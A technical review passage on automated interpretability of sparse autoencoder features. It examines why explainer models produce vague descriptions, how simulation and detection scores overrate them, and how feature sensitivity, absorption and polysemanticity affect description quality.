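Top-activating examples show an explainer model where a feature activates, but not which earlier words made it activate. The examples may also all be of one kind, and they rarely include a similar passage on which the feature stays at zero. Even a capable explainer model can therefore produce a vague description.

### The marked token and the cause

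Attention can make a feature's value on one token depend mostly on an earlier token. Suppose that, for the invented feature that activates on "minutes" in a command, the word "minutes" adds 3 to the dot product with the encoder vector, the information about the command adds 4, and the feature's constant is −5. In "Simmer the lentils for twenty minutes", the value on "minutes" is 3 + 4 − 5 = 2. Without the command it would be 3 − 5 = −2, which ReLU turns into zero. The explainer model receives a 2 on "minutes" and a 0 on "Simmer", although "Simmer" contributed more to the activation.

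Prompts for explainer models often don't make this distinction. Puri and colleagues call the marked tokens "tokens causing activation" in their prompt, and Paulo and colleagues tell the explainer model that the numbers after each passage show how important each token is. Both statements are correct for a token-based feature but misleading for a context-dependent one.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues give an example in which the marks are almost no help. L21F612, feature 612 of the layer 21 transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, often activates on "and", "our", "in" and "the" in passages about anatomy. These words are among the most common in English, but the feature rarely activates on them in other contexts. An explainer model that relies on the marks might answer "common function words", and the feature would mostly stay at zero on text written from that description. If the explainer uses the rest of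 the passage instead, it may guess "anatomy", which is a much better description. But nothing in its input indicates which of the surrounding words matter, and the MaxAct* prompt discourages it from looking at them.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues traced which earlier features contributed to these activations. In the anatomical passages, they included one for arms and other body parts, one for joints and bone disease, and one that activates on "our". The marked word can therefore contribute, but much of the contribution comes from the medical subject. L21F612 also helps the model produce the names of body parts. After "flexion in", for instance, the model continued with "knee", although the passage had not yet mentioned a body part. The feature may well activate where the name of a body part is likely to come next, which would explain why the marks fall on such ordinary words.

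How often the marked token is the whole trigger seems to depend on the layer. EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, reported a test of this in a July 2024 blog post, using a random sample of 1,000 features from GPT-2. The team looked for features whose stronger activations fell on at most 20 different tokens, then placed each of those tokens among 19 random ones to see whether the feature still activated. In the earlier layers, a substantial share of features did. The team also looked for features that activate after particular tokens, again at most 20, and found only a handful. This suggests that when context matters, the trigger probably seldom depends on just one neighbouring word.

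The same post reports an early sign of the problem that FADE later measured. The team had a language model write ten texts from each of 300 feature descriptions. For a significant fraction of the descriptions, the texts failed to activate the feature. The team suggested that the model may have been poor at writing the texts or that the descriptions may have lacked critical context.

Sometimes the passage does not contain the trigger. Paulo and colleagues ran the model on 256-token stretches of text but gave the explainer model only 32 of those tokens, with the active token at any position. If the active token is third in the passage, the explainer model gets only two of the earlier tokens that could have influenced it, and as many as 224 may be missing. Paulo and colleagues expected their method to do badly on features that depend on long contexts and left those for later work. In *Massive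 Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), each passage consists of the active token and up to 32 tokens before it. This uses the space better because later tokens cannot have contributed to the activation.

Short passages also mislead people. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, had five PhD students explore the features of a news classifier with a tool that shows the most active token and a few tokens around it. A common request was to see the whole article. Users can also test a feature by typing in text, but a passage copied from the examples may activate it differently, since the words that influenced the original activation can be elsewhere in the article.

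However, cut-off passages can't explain the low Clarity that Puri and colleagues found. They ran single sentences through the model, so each sentence contained all the text that could have activated the feature. The explainer model therefore received the triggers, but nothing indicated which words they were.

### Passages from the top of the range

A feature may activate most strongly on one kind of text and less strongly on several others. Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 sentences with the highest activations for the "minutes" feature are from recipes, and the other 50 are from other kinds of instructions. If an explainer model gets 15 of these sentences at random, there is a 46% chance that all of them are from recipes. With 50 sentences the chance falls to 7%, but the explainer may still treat three or so instructions for routers and washing machines as noise among 47 recipes.

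Golimblevskaia and colleagues argue that this happens even to mildly polysemantic features. If one kind of text dominates the strongest activations, they write, the description almost always covers only that kind. L21F612, for example, also activates around dashes and on medical abbreviations, and a description based on the anatomical passages would miss both.

Paulo and colleagues had a language model describe features from the passages that activate them most strongly, and again from passages across the whole range of activation strengths. They scored each description by how accurately another model could use it to tell activating passages from others, where guessing scores about 0.5. For one feature, the description from the strongest passages mentioned buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect, and scored 0.74. Passages from the whole range showed that the feature also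 activates on "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and the resulting description scored 0.93. For a food feature, the strongest passages gave the better description. It mentioned food and leftovers and scored 0.89, while the description from the whole range referred to words that occur near prepositions and articles and scored 0.54.

Descriptions based on examples from the whole activation range did better on average than those based on only the strongest examples. Part of this advantage comes from the test, because Paulo and colleagues also drew the activating test passages evenly from the whole range. They acknowledge that the advantage would disappear in a test that used only the strongest passages.

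The narrow description of "buffer" is a fairly harmless error for someone who wants to know the feature's trigger. Text about buffers presumably activates the feature, so Clarity would be high even though the description leaves out Buffy. Sampling from the top is more misleading when the strongest passages share a topic that isn't part of the trigger. The description of the "minutes" feature mentions cooking for this reason, and including a few weaker passages about routers would prevent that.

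Weak activations help identify the trigger only if they are still related to it. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate roughly 1,000 activating examples for each of four features, based on how well each example fit their interpretation of the feature. Strong activations were highly specific to that interpretation. Weaker ones were often for related concepts or more general versions of the same concept, and the team did not expect the very weakest to mean much. They suspected that some of the weakest came from interference, since the vectors of different features are not exactly at right angles. The four features had straightforward interpretations, so other features may lose specificity at higher activation levels.

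A plain random sample consists mostly of weak activations because they are far more common. Golimblevskaia and colleagues correct for this by dividing the activations into 20 bands and giving each activation in a band of *n* a weight of 1/*n*<sup>0.9</sup>. The band's total weight is therefore *n*<sup>0.1</sup>, so a band with a thousand times as many activations as another is only about twice as likely to supply a passage.

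They conclude that sampling the whole range gives a more faithful picture of a feature, but their scores do not show this. They wrote descriptions from both kinds of sample using one of their own methods, which picks out the tokens that contributed through attention. Averaged over the ten layers they report, Clarity was about 0.60 for the top of the range and 0.40 for the whole range. Purity, which ought to benefit from a wider sample, was 0.64 and 0.44. However, the top samples came from 2.3 billion tokens of text and the whole-range samples from 24 million. The larger corpus could account for the difference, so the experiment does not establish which way of sampling is better.

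Some researchers now give explainer models both the passages that activate a feature most strongly and passages from across its activation range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* used up to ten of the strongest passages and five from each quarter of the range. This selection includes weaker cases as well as the clearest ones, but no passages where the feature is inactive.

### Only passages where the feature is active

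Suppose an explainer model receives these passages for another invented feature:

- We flew to «Paris» in May.
- The last train to «Paris» had already left.
- Her brother cycled to «Paris» for charity.

Several descriptions fit all of them. Now add one sentence on which the feature stays at zero, "We spent a weekend in Paris and flew home on Monday":

| Description | Fits the three active passages | Fits the inactive sentence |
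|---|---|---|
| The word "Paris" | Yes | Yes |
| "Paris" in a sentence about travel | Yes | Yes |
| "Paris" after "to" | Yes | No |

The inactive sentence fits the first two descriptions, so they must be too broad. More passages like the original three could not have shown this, because every sentence containing "to Paris" also contains "Paris". Additional active passages can only show that a description is too narrow.

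An explainer model that sees no passages where the feature is inactive has to choose between descriptions on other grounds, and its instructions favour the broad one. Paulo and colleagues ask the model what the passages have in common. "The word 'Paris'" is a correct answer, and the shortest. One worked example in Puri and colleagues' prompt shows three sentences with "all" marked in each and gives the answer as "Presence of the word 'all'".

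An inactive sentence can help to choose between the three descriptions only if it is a near miss, meaning that it fits at least one of them. "The committee will publish its report in June" fits none. Nearly all inactive text is like this, so researchers have to look for near misses. If one passage in 10,000 contains "Paris", there is only a 0.5% chance of finding the word in 50 random inactive passages. Paulo and colleagues point out that, because most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, random inactive passages cannot show whether a feature responds to a token in general or only in a certain context.

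The explainer model does get some near misses by chance. If a passage contains "Paris" twice and only the second is marked, the first is a near miss. The long excerpts OpenAI used for neurons must have contained more of these than single sentences do. But an explainer model prompted to concentrate on the marked words may well overlook an unmarked one.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* collects up to 50 near misses for each feature, which are passages where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar decoder vector is active. It uses them only to score the finished descriptions, so a near miss could lower a description's score, but the explainer model could not use it to improve the description.

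### Weak or underfed explainer models

A simpler theory is that the explainer models were too weak or needed more help. Puri and colleagues tested this on SAE features by changing one part of the procedure at a time. A worked example here is a set of passages in the prompt together with the answer the explainer model should give.

| What they varied | Settings | Mean Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | 0, 2, 5, 20 | 0.53, 0.57, 0.60, 0.61 |
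| Passages for each feature | 5, 15, 50 | 0.56, 0.57, 0.60 |
| Explainer model | Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o | 0.39, 0.51, 0.54, 0.58, 0.61 |

Very small explainer models write worse descriptions. The smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, often failed to follow the answer format. Above that size the gains are modest: GPT-4o, a far more capable model, scored 0.10 higher than Llama 3.2 3B. Worked examples added 0.08, of which 0.07 came from the first five.

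Some of these differences could be due to chance. If each average has a standard error of about 0.013, the difference between two independent averages has a standard error of about 0.018. The 0.03 difference between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o is less than twice that, while the 0.08 difference from worked examples is more than four times that. The comparisons are more precise if Puri and colleagues scored the same features each time.

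With their usual settings of two worked examples and 15 passages, Puri and colleagues got a Clarity score of 0.57. Using 20 worked examples added 0.04, using 50 passages added 0.03, and GPT-4o scored 0.03 higher than GPT-4o mini. They did not report a test of all three changes together. If the gains added up in full, Clarity would reach about 0.67. This estimate is generous, since two of the changes could easily improve the same descriptions. Even at 0.67, many test texts would not activate their features.

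The tests varied how many passages the explainer model received, from 5 to 50, but always drew them from the same top 1,000 sentences, and the feature was active in all of them. If the missing information isn't in those sentences, we would expect extra passages to bring only small gains. The small gains don't prove this, though, because features that activate erratically, or poor test texts from GPT-4o mini, would also keep the scores low.

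One of EleutherAI's researchers described 35 features himself, and the team found the language models' descriptions similar to his. Paulo and colleagues later reported that descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and a human scored about the same. If a specialist does no better than Llama, lack of ability is unlikely to be the main problem. However, the comparison is small, and the scores measured how well descriptions help to recognise activating passages, which is easier than writing new ones.

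All the explainer models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier. A current model might guess better, for instance if it had learned that features often depend on the preceding word. It would then be more likely to guess "'Paris' after 'to'", but the three passages would still not show whether that guess was right.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, warn that more context can make descriptions vaguer. They cite EleutherAI's post, which supports a narrower claim. The EleutherAI team gave the explainer model other kinds of information, such as activation values and the tokens that the feature promotes, and also tried having it reason step by step. None of this improved the scores significantly. When it reasoned step by step, the model tended to dwell on irrelevant details and write vague descriptions. The team thought that the model's size, or the compressed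 form in which they ran it, might be responsible. Their finding does not concern longer passages or more passages.

Later results do not support the warning in its general form. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 70B's descriptions had a median score of 0.73 at picking out activating passages when it reasoned step by step, and 0.74 when it did not. Small changes in passage length also made little difference to the scores. In Puri and colleagues' tests, Clarity rose slightly with more passages. The warning fits better when the additional passages are more varied. Paulo and colleagues' explainer model identified food in the most strongly activating passages, but wrote about prepositions and articles when weaker ones were mixed in.

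## Why do common scores pass vague descriptions?

Researchers usually score a description on existing text, by testing how well a language model can use it to predict where the feature is active. Predicting activity is easier than writing new text that activates the feature, and a description can score well without naming the trigger. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) names two dominant scoring systems of this kind: simulation, which OpenAI introduced for neurons, and detection, which Paulo and colleagues developed for sparse features.

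### Simulation and detection

In simulation, a language model reads the description and a passage, then guesses the feature's activation on each token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the guesses and the real activations, which is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to image models. It tests each description on ten inputs, five drawn from those that activate the feature most strongly and five chosen at random.

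In detection scoring, a model uses a feature's description to predict only whether each passage activates the feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical version. GPT-4o mini writes the description from up to 15 of the feature's top-activating examples. A separate instance of GPT-4o mini then gets the description and 100 passages, and predicts which ones activate the feature. Fifty of them do, at varying strengths, and the other 50 are random passages that don't. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives about 0.5.

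About half of the passages in either test activate the feature. The other half are random, and few of them contain anything like the trigger. In ordinary text, hardly any passages activate the feature.

### "Stop" and "don't stop"

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe a feature from OpenAI's earlier work that activates at the end of the phrase "don't stop" or "can't stop". A description that covers every "stop" still gets a high simulation score. They warn that such overly broad descriptions have good recall but poor precision, and can create an illusion of interpretability.

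Suppose that 10 of 1,000 passages activate the feature and 40 others contain "stop" in some other phrase. Someone who relies on the description "stop" will expect the feature to activate on all 50 and be right about 10, a precision of 20%.

In a detection test, a judge who applies "stop" literally gets all the activating passages right. Of the 990 inactive passages, 40 (4%) contain "stop", so about 2 of the 50 chosen at random for the test will mislead the judge, giving a score of about 98%. In roughly one test out of eight, none of the 50 contains the word and the score is perfect.

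More generally, let *r* be the description's recall, *q* the share of inactive passages that fit it, and π the share of all passages that activate the feature. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{r + (1 - q)}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi)\,q}$$

Only precision depends on π, the feature's real frequency. The balanced test sets π to one half, so a small *q* looks harmless even when misleading passages far outnumber activating ones in real text.

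If 7 of the 10 activating passages contain "don't stop" and 3 contain "can't stop", three possible descriptions compare as follows:

| Description | Precision | Recall | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 20% | 100% | 98% |
| "don't stop" | 100% | 70% | 85% |
| "don't stop" or "can't stop" | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Text written to match the description "don't stop" would always activate the feature, but this description scores 13 points lower than the vague description "stop". A researcher who generated several descriptions and kept the highest-scoring one could easily end up with "stop".

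Simulation scoring is lenient for the same reason. Suppose each of the five strongest passages has 64 tokens and one "stop" that activates the feature. Suppose also that all real activations are equally strong and the simulating model predicts the same high value on every "stop". There is an 82% chance that the five random passages contain no "stop" on which the feature is inactive, and the correlation is then 1. With one such "stop", it is still 0.91. Over all 1,000 passages, it would be only 0.45.

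*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* found a similar bias in AUC, a score that also doesn't depend on how rare activation is. AUC fell in 95% of cases when the researchers made a concept too narrow by removing labels, but in only 59% when they made it too generic by adding extra ones. Inverse AUC had the opposite weakness, falling in nearly all cases when the concept was too generic and in 53% when it was too narrow.

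### Rarer features

Gao and colleagues write that the problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become sparser and more specific. Suppose a larger SAE has a feature that activates on "don't stop" only in song lyrics. It activates on 1 passage in 1,000, and not on the other 49 that contain "stop". The precision of "stop" as a description drops from 20% to 2%, but its detection accuracy only drops from 98% to 97.5%.

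When the relevant words are rare, misleading passages affect accuracy less and are harder to find. If the 10 activating and 40 misleading passages came from 100,000 passages instead of 1,000, precision would still be 20%, but accuracy would rise to 99.96%. A researcher would have to go through about 25,000 inactive passages to find ten misleading ones for this feature alone.

Measuring precision takes a lot of compute when a large model has to read every passage. Gao and colleagues considered it impractical with GPT-4 as the simulating model. They used token patterns instead of English descriptions because a program can match these against a lot of text with little compute. The pattern for one feature had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while the pattern for another had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

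### High scorers under other tests

Huang and colleagues tested descriptions that had all scored well in simulation, but on average more than a third of the texts that fit a description did not activate its neuron.

Puri and colleagues made a similar comparison on neurons from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using Transluce's descriptions. They took the 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores and compared their FADE scores with the whole sample's average. Clarity and Responsiveness were only slightly higher, and Purity was lower. MaxAct* descriptions of the same neurons had slightly lower Clarity but much higher Responsiveness and Purity. They think this is because Transluce had fine-tuned its explainer model on descriptions that did well in simulation.

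The lower Purity probably reflects a different error from the one in the "stop" example. Many of these neurons are polysemantic, so a description can predict a neuron's strongest activations but omit other things that activate it. The small gain in Clarity is more relevant to vague descriptions, because it means selecting descriptions by simulation score did little to improve the text written from them. Puri and colleagues made this comparison on neurons and did not repeat it on sparse features.

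### One description for many features

A vague description may fit several features equally well. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalysed 722 SAE features from two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, that researchers had described by hand. The features had only 235 different descriptions, and about 82% of them shared theirs with at least one other feature. The description "plural nouns" was used for 101 features. Identifying one feature out of 722 takes 9.5 bits, but the descriptions supplied 6.65 bits on average, which leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven equally likely features.

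A shared description can still be correct, because features in different layers may have the same trigger. The sample is also narrow, since its most common descriptions mostly concern singular and plural forms. Features chosen at random would probably share fewer descriptions. McCann expects the problem to be at least as bad for machine-written descriptions but did not measure it.

The researchers' notes are better evidence that descriptions omit triggers. The notes on some "plural nouns" features include conditions that the description leaves out, such as "algebra contexts" or "scientific contexts". Of the 70 features with notes, 39 have a note that qualifies the description with a word like "mostly" or "except".

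Detection would give some vague descriptions low scores on random passages, although McCann argues that it cannot reveal this problem, because two features with the same description and the same activations on the test passages must get the same score. If a feature activates on plural nouns only in algebra, most inactive passages still contain a plural noun, so "plural nouns" would score close to chance. Vague descriptions pass when they name something uncommon in ordinary text, such as "stop" or "belt".

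McCann proposes a stricter test that compares each feature with its neighbours, meaning other features that are often active on the same texts. A judge gets the description and two passages, one that activates only the feature and one that activates only a neighbour, and picks the passage that fits the description better. A description that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the test takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a single detection score, and McCann has not yet tried it on real descriptions. Another proposal, which takes less compute, divides the detection score by the number of features with the same description. This seems less useful, because it would penalise accurate descriptions, and an explainer model could avoid the penalty by changing a word.

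### Harder inactive passages

If all 50 inactive passages in the detection test contained "stop", the vague description would score 50%, no better than guessing. Ma and colleagues, whose work McCann cites, look for such passages by searching for text similar to the activating text. Dugan and colleagues also recommend harder inactive passages, along with synthetic text. Synthetic text can supply near misses when the corpus has none, as when "Tom" always follows "Hello".

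Tests already on Neuronpedia fall far short of this standard. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines fuzzing, a variant of detection in which the judge decides whether marked tokens fit the description. A stored test for a GPT-2 Small feature has 20 activating passages and 5 inactive ones, so a judge that always answered yes would be right 80% of the time. If the 5 inactive passages were a random sample, there would be about an 80% chance that none contained a misleading "stop".

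The position of the marks can also reveal the answer. Each activating passage is a window of 17 tokens with the strongest activation in the middle, so the ninth token is marked, which is almost never true of the inactive passages. Checking that token would be enough to score well without the description. Language models don't seem to do this, because they rarely followed the cue when it pointed to the wrong answer. But there were only 16 such cases for each model, and the models' accuracy tended to be higher on features where simply counting the marks worked well.

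### Scores for partly random SAEs

People also average these scores to compare whole SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the averages can be used to distinguish a trained SAE from one with largely random parts. In one experiment on Gemma 2 2B, they kept each decoder vector close to its random starting value, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. They report detection scores of 0.87 for this partly random baseline and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

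However, the encoder vectors, which determine when a feature activates, were still trained in that experiment. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed them at random values instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7, so detection scores do depend on how coherent the triggers are. The 0.87 shows that a high score is poor evidence for meaningful decoder vectors, but not that the descriptions were vague. Some may have been. One high-scoring description was "terms related to measurements and quantities", which fits a great deal of text. Nobody has reported whether new text written from it activates the feature.

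Heap and colleagues, whom McCann cites, found similar scores for SAEs trained on real language models and on models with random weights. Even a random model's activations contain information about the current token, so some of its features could plausibly respond to particular words and be easy to describe.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the detection score in SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests. Five runs on the same SAE with different random seeds gave a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. From this, Chanin calculates that a difference of 0.016 between two single runs is large enough to be reliable. The gap between Korznikov and colleagues' scores of 0.87 and 0.90 would pass that threshold, but their scores may be noisier because they used a single run with 200 features per SAE.

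Chanin also trained four closely related SAE variants, each from three random starting points. Only 7 of 34 metrics distinguished the variants clearly better than chance, and detection was not one of them. The detection score may be too coarse, or the variants' features may have been equally easy to describe. Chanin could not check detection against known features either, because the synthetic features used in that part of the audit have no meaning in natural language.

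### The case for these scores

Detection takes little enough compute to run on very large numbers of features, and it catches descriptions that are simply wrong. If a feature activates on "stop" and its description is "river names", the judge will do no better than chance.

High recall is also useful to someone who knows a feature is active and wants to know what the passage contains. In the "stop" example, all ten passages that activate the feature contain the word. But the description is unreliable for predicting whether new text will activate the feature, because four out of five predictions of activation will be wrong.

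The scores have also supported the main argument for SAEs, that their features are easier to interpret than neurons. Chiaburu and colleagues cite several studies with this result, including Paulo and colleagues' work, and note that OpenAI found that the simulation score agreed with human judgements. They checked their own version for images in a user study. But SAE features may score higher than neurons partly because they respond to rarer things. If their descriptions name less common things, random inactive passages will resemble them less often, and even a vague description will get a high score. Testing both SAE features and neurons on near misses would show how much of the difference remains.

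## Is the description at fault, or the feature?

A low Clarity score can mean that the explainer model missed a trigger that could be described in a few words. It can also mean that no short description would be accurate, because the feature activates on some texts of a certain kind and not on others, for no apparent reason. A better explainer model helps only in the first case. The Clarity score can't distinguish the two cases because its test texts always come from a description.

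### Test texts without a description

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, left the description out. They gave a language model a feature's activating examples, asked for more text of the same kind, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. This share is the feature's sensitivity. They measured it in three steps:

1. They ran 2 million tokens of text through the model and collected 15 activating examples for each feature. Ten were the strongest, and they sampled the other five with a preference for high activations. Each example was the active token with ten tokens on either side.
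2. They marked the active tokens and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts. The prompt told it to keep whatever all the examples had in common and to vary only what varied among them.
3. They ran the new texts through the model and recorded the share that activated the feature.

Many features no longer activated on their own examples once these were cut to 21 tokens. Tian and colleagues kept a feature only if at least 90% of its shortened examples still activated it, and they dropped features that activated too rarely to provide 15 examples.

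Their most detailed results are for a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 features sampled, 2,061 passed the filters. Most of these had high sensitivity, but some that looked easy to interpret did not. Among the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on SAEBench's automated interpretability test, 82 (6%) activated on no more than half of their new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Eight never activated, although for three of these the reason may be that GPT-4.1-mini put the relevant words at the start of the text, with no context before them.

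These scores would mean little if GPT-4.1-mini had written poor imitations. To check this, annotators, including at least one member of the team, compared 102 texts with the relevant feature's examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the 24 real activating examples. They rated only one failed text "unrelated". They rated all 16 texts generated for some other feature "unrelated" or "weakly related".

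In the check, people could not see what was wrong with the failed texts, but they may have missed something. If a feature activates on "Paris" only after "to", a writer might imitate its examples with "We spent a week in Paris", and an annotator might well find the imitation perfect. The feature would get a low sensitivity even though its trigger can be described exactly as "Paris" after "to".

### Sensitivity in larger SAEs

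Tian and colleagues also compared 29 Gemma Scope SAEs of different sizes. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. The decline remained after they adjusted for how often features activate. They then tested seven SAE variants from SAEBench, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. Features were less sensitive in wider SAEs for all seven variants, including the Matryoshka SAE, which was designed to avoid the problems of scaling.

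The filters removed 51% of the features from the 65K SAEs and 79% from the largest ones. If the removed features are less sensitive than the rest, the real decline is steeper than the measured one.

Clarity also falls with size, but sensitivity seems to fall too little to explain most of that decline. Sensitivity fell by about 0.07 over four doublings in size, while Clarity fell by 0.09 to 0.14 over the two doublings from 16K to 65K.

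The two measures differ more in level than in trend. At 65K, fewer than one imitation in ten failed to activate its feature, whereas more than half of the texts written from MaxAct* descriptions probably failed. Going by these figures, the description is usually at fault. But the comparison leaves out half of the features, which the filters removed. If none of those had activated on any new text, the average sensitivity would have been 0.49 × 0.93, or about 0.46, the same as the Clarity of the MaxAct* descriptions. That assumption is extreme, because even a feature that activates on 85% of its shortened examples fails the filter. Still, the removed features probably include many that depend on a long stretch of context, and those are hard to describe. The two experiments also used different layers and different models to write the texts.

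Part of a feature's unreliability can come from the rule that an SAE uses to keep its features sparse. A TopK SAE allows only the *k* highest-scoring features to be active at once. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained such SAEs on GPT-2 and tested whether a feature that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. They varied *k* and the number of features separately. These are the averages for rare features, which they define as active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs:

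| What they varied | Settings | Sensitivity of rare features |
|---|---|---|
| *k* | 32, 64, 128 | 0.645, 0.591, 0.497 |
| Number of features | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575, 0.589, 0.570 |

Raising *k* made rare features less reliable, while adding features made almost no difference. Huang, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the cutoff. When *k* is large, the features near the cutoff have nearly equal scores, so a slight change in wording can reorder them. One rare feature ranked 128th, the last active place, by a margin of 0.022. After the sentence was paraphrased with the same content, the feature fell to 155th and became inactive. Active features closest to the cutoff dropped out in 94.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

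Activation of a feature near the cutoff depends partly on how many other features score higher on the same input. A description of the text could not easily include that condition.

Tian and colleagues found the opposite: at a given size, SAEs with more active features had higher average sensitivity. Both results may be right, since the fall in the GPT-2 experiments was concentrated in rare features. The measurements also differ. Huang, Jiang and colleagues averaged a text's token vectors into a single vector before applying the SAE, so their figures do not describe activations on single tokens. A paraphrase can also remove the trigger, so a feature for the word "begin" should not activate if the paraphrase uses "start". Widening an SAE can lower sensitivity too. On Gemma 2 9B, with *k* fixed at 64, going from 16,384 to 65,536 features lowered the sensitivity of rare features from 0.672 to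 0.647.

They also tried to fix this by adding a training term that keeps the features active on a text ranked above their closest competitors on its paraphrase. On held-out texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare features in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555, but it made no clear difference on Gemma 2 9B.

### Splitting and absorption

Sometimes the cause of an odd trigger is known. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that track the first letter of a word. Such features are convenient to test because anyone can check whether a word begins with S.

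One SAE for Gemma 2 2B has two features for words beginning with L, one for capital L and one for lowercase. This is an example of feature splitting, where several narrower features divide up what could be one feature, and might be one in a smaller SAE. The description "words beginning with L" is too broad for either feature, but adding "capital" or "lowercase" corrects it.

Feature absorption is harder to describe. In another SAE, one feature activates on most words that begin with S but not on "short". The same SAE has a feature for the word "short", whose decoder vector includes a component meaning "starts with S". When Chanin and colleagues set the "short" feature to zero, the model became much worse at naming the first letter of "short". When they removed the "starts with S" component from that feature before repeating the test, the effect disappeared. This suggests that the "short"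 feature was supplying the first-letter information in place of the "starts with S" feature.

The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Let **p** be the direction for "starts with S" and **s** the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The SAE has to reconstruct **p** + **s** whenever "short" appears. It can do so with two features, each with an activation of 1, or with a single feature whose decoder vector is the sum:

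$$\lambda\,(1\cdot\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert + 1\cdot\lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert) = 2\lambda \qquad\qquad \lambda\cdot 1\cdot\lVert\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{s}\rVert = \sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\,\lambda$$

Both reconstructions are perfect, and the second has the lower penalty. But the second is perfect only if the "starts with S" feature is inactive on "short", since **p** would otherwise be added twice. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them exactly. When one occurred only alongside another, more general one, the SAE learned a feature for the general one that was inactive whenever the specific one was present.

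They found absorption in every SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. A full description of the S feature would have to say "words beginning with S, except 'short'" and then list the other exceptions, which a reader could not have predicted.

How much this lowers Clarity depends on the concept. A test text about almost anything contains several words beginning with S, so it hardly matters if the feature misses one. Absorption would matter more in Tian and colleagues' example, where a feature for mathematics is inactive whenever a feature for algebra is active. A language model asked to write about mathematics has to write about some branch of it, and each branch may have its own feature.

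In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang describe another pattern, feature sharding, in which several features write nearly the same thing but activate in different contexts. For example, in an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature activates on "the" and another on possessives such as "their" and "whose". Their decoder vectors are much more similar (cosine similarity 0.74) than their encoder vectors (0.21). In a sample of text, the two features activated 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Adding either decoder vector to the stream made the model more likely to produce "aim" on most of the prompts tested.

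Zhang and Wang suggest that an SAE could divide the concept of colour in this way, with each feature responding to colour only in a certain grammatical role or part of a text. An explainer model would probably describe them all as "colour". Unlike a list of exceptions, such a condition can fit in a short description if somebody finds it.

### Several triggers in one feature

No short description covers all the triggers of a polysemantic feature. The omissions mainly lower Purity, but Clarity also falls when the explainer model generalizes across all the examples and produces a vague phrase that fits none of the triggers well.

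*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf et al., 2025) avoids this by giving each feature five descriptions. The method takes 1,000 texts from the top 1% by average activation, sorts them by meaning into five clusters, and has Gemini 1.5 Pro describe the 20 strongest texts in each cluster. OpenAI had flagged one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM gave it separate descriptions for quantities and time periods, for personal experiences, and for the words "a" and "an". Golimblevskaia and colleagues cluster examples by the earlier features that contributed to the activation, rather than by meaning.

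Kopf and colleagues score a description by generating texts from it and calculating the AUC, the same share of winning pairs that Clarity is based on. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They compare PRISM with OpenAI's descriptions for GPT-2 XL and with an output-centric method by Gur-Arieh and colleagues for the other models.

| Features | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, mean of five | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
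| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The best of five descriptions tends to score higher than a single one by chance alone. When Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65. With the right descriptions, it scored 0.85. Multiple descriptions therefore do seem to help with neurons, but there is no sign that they help with SAE features.

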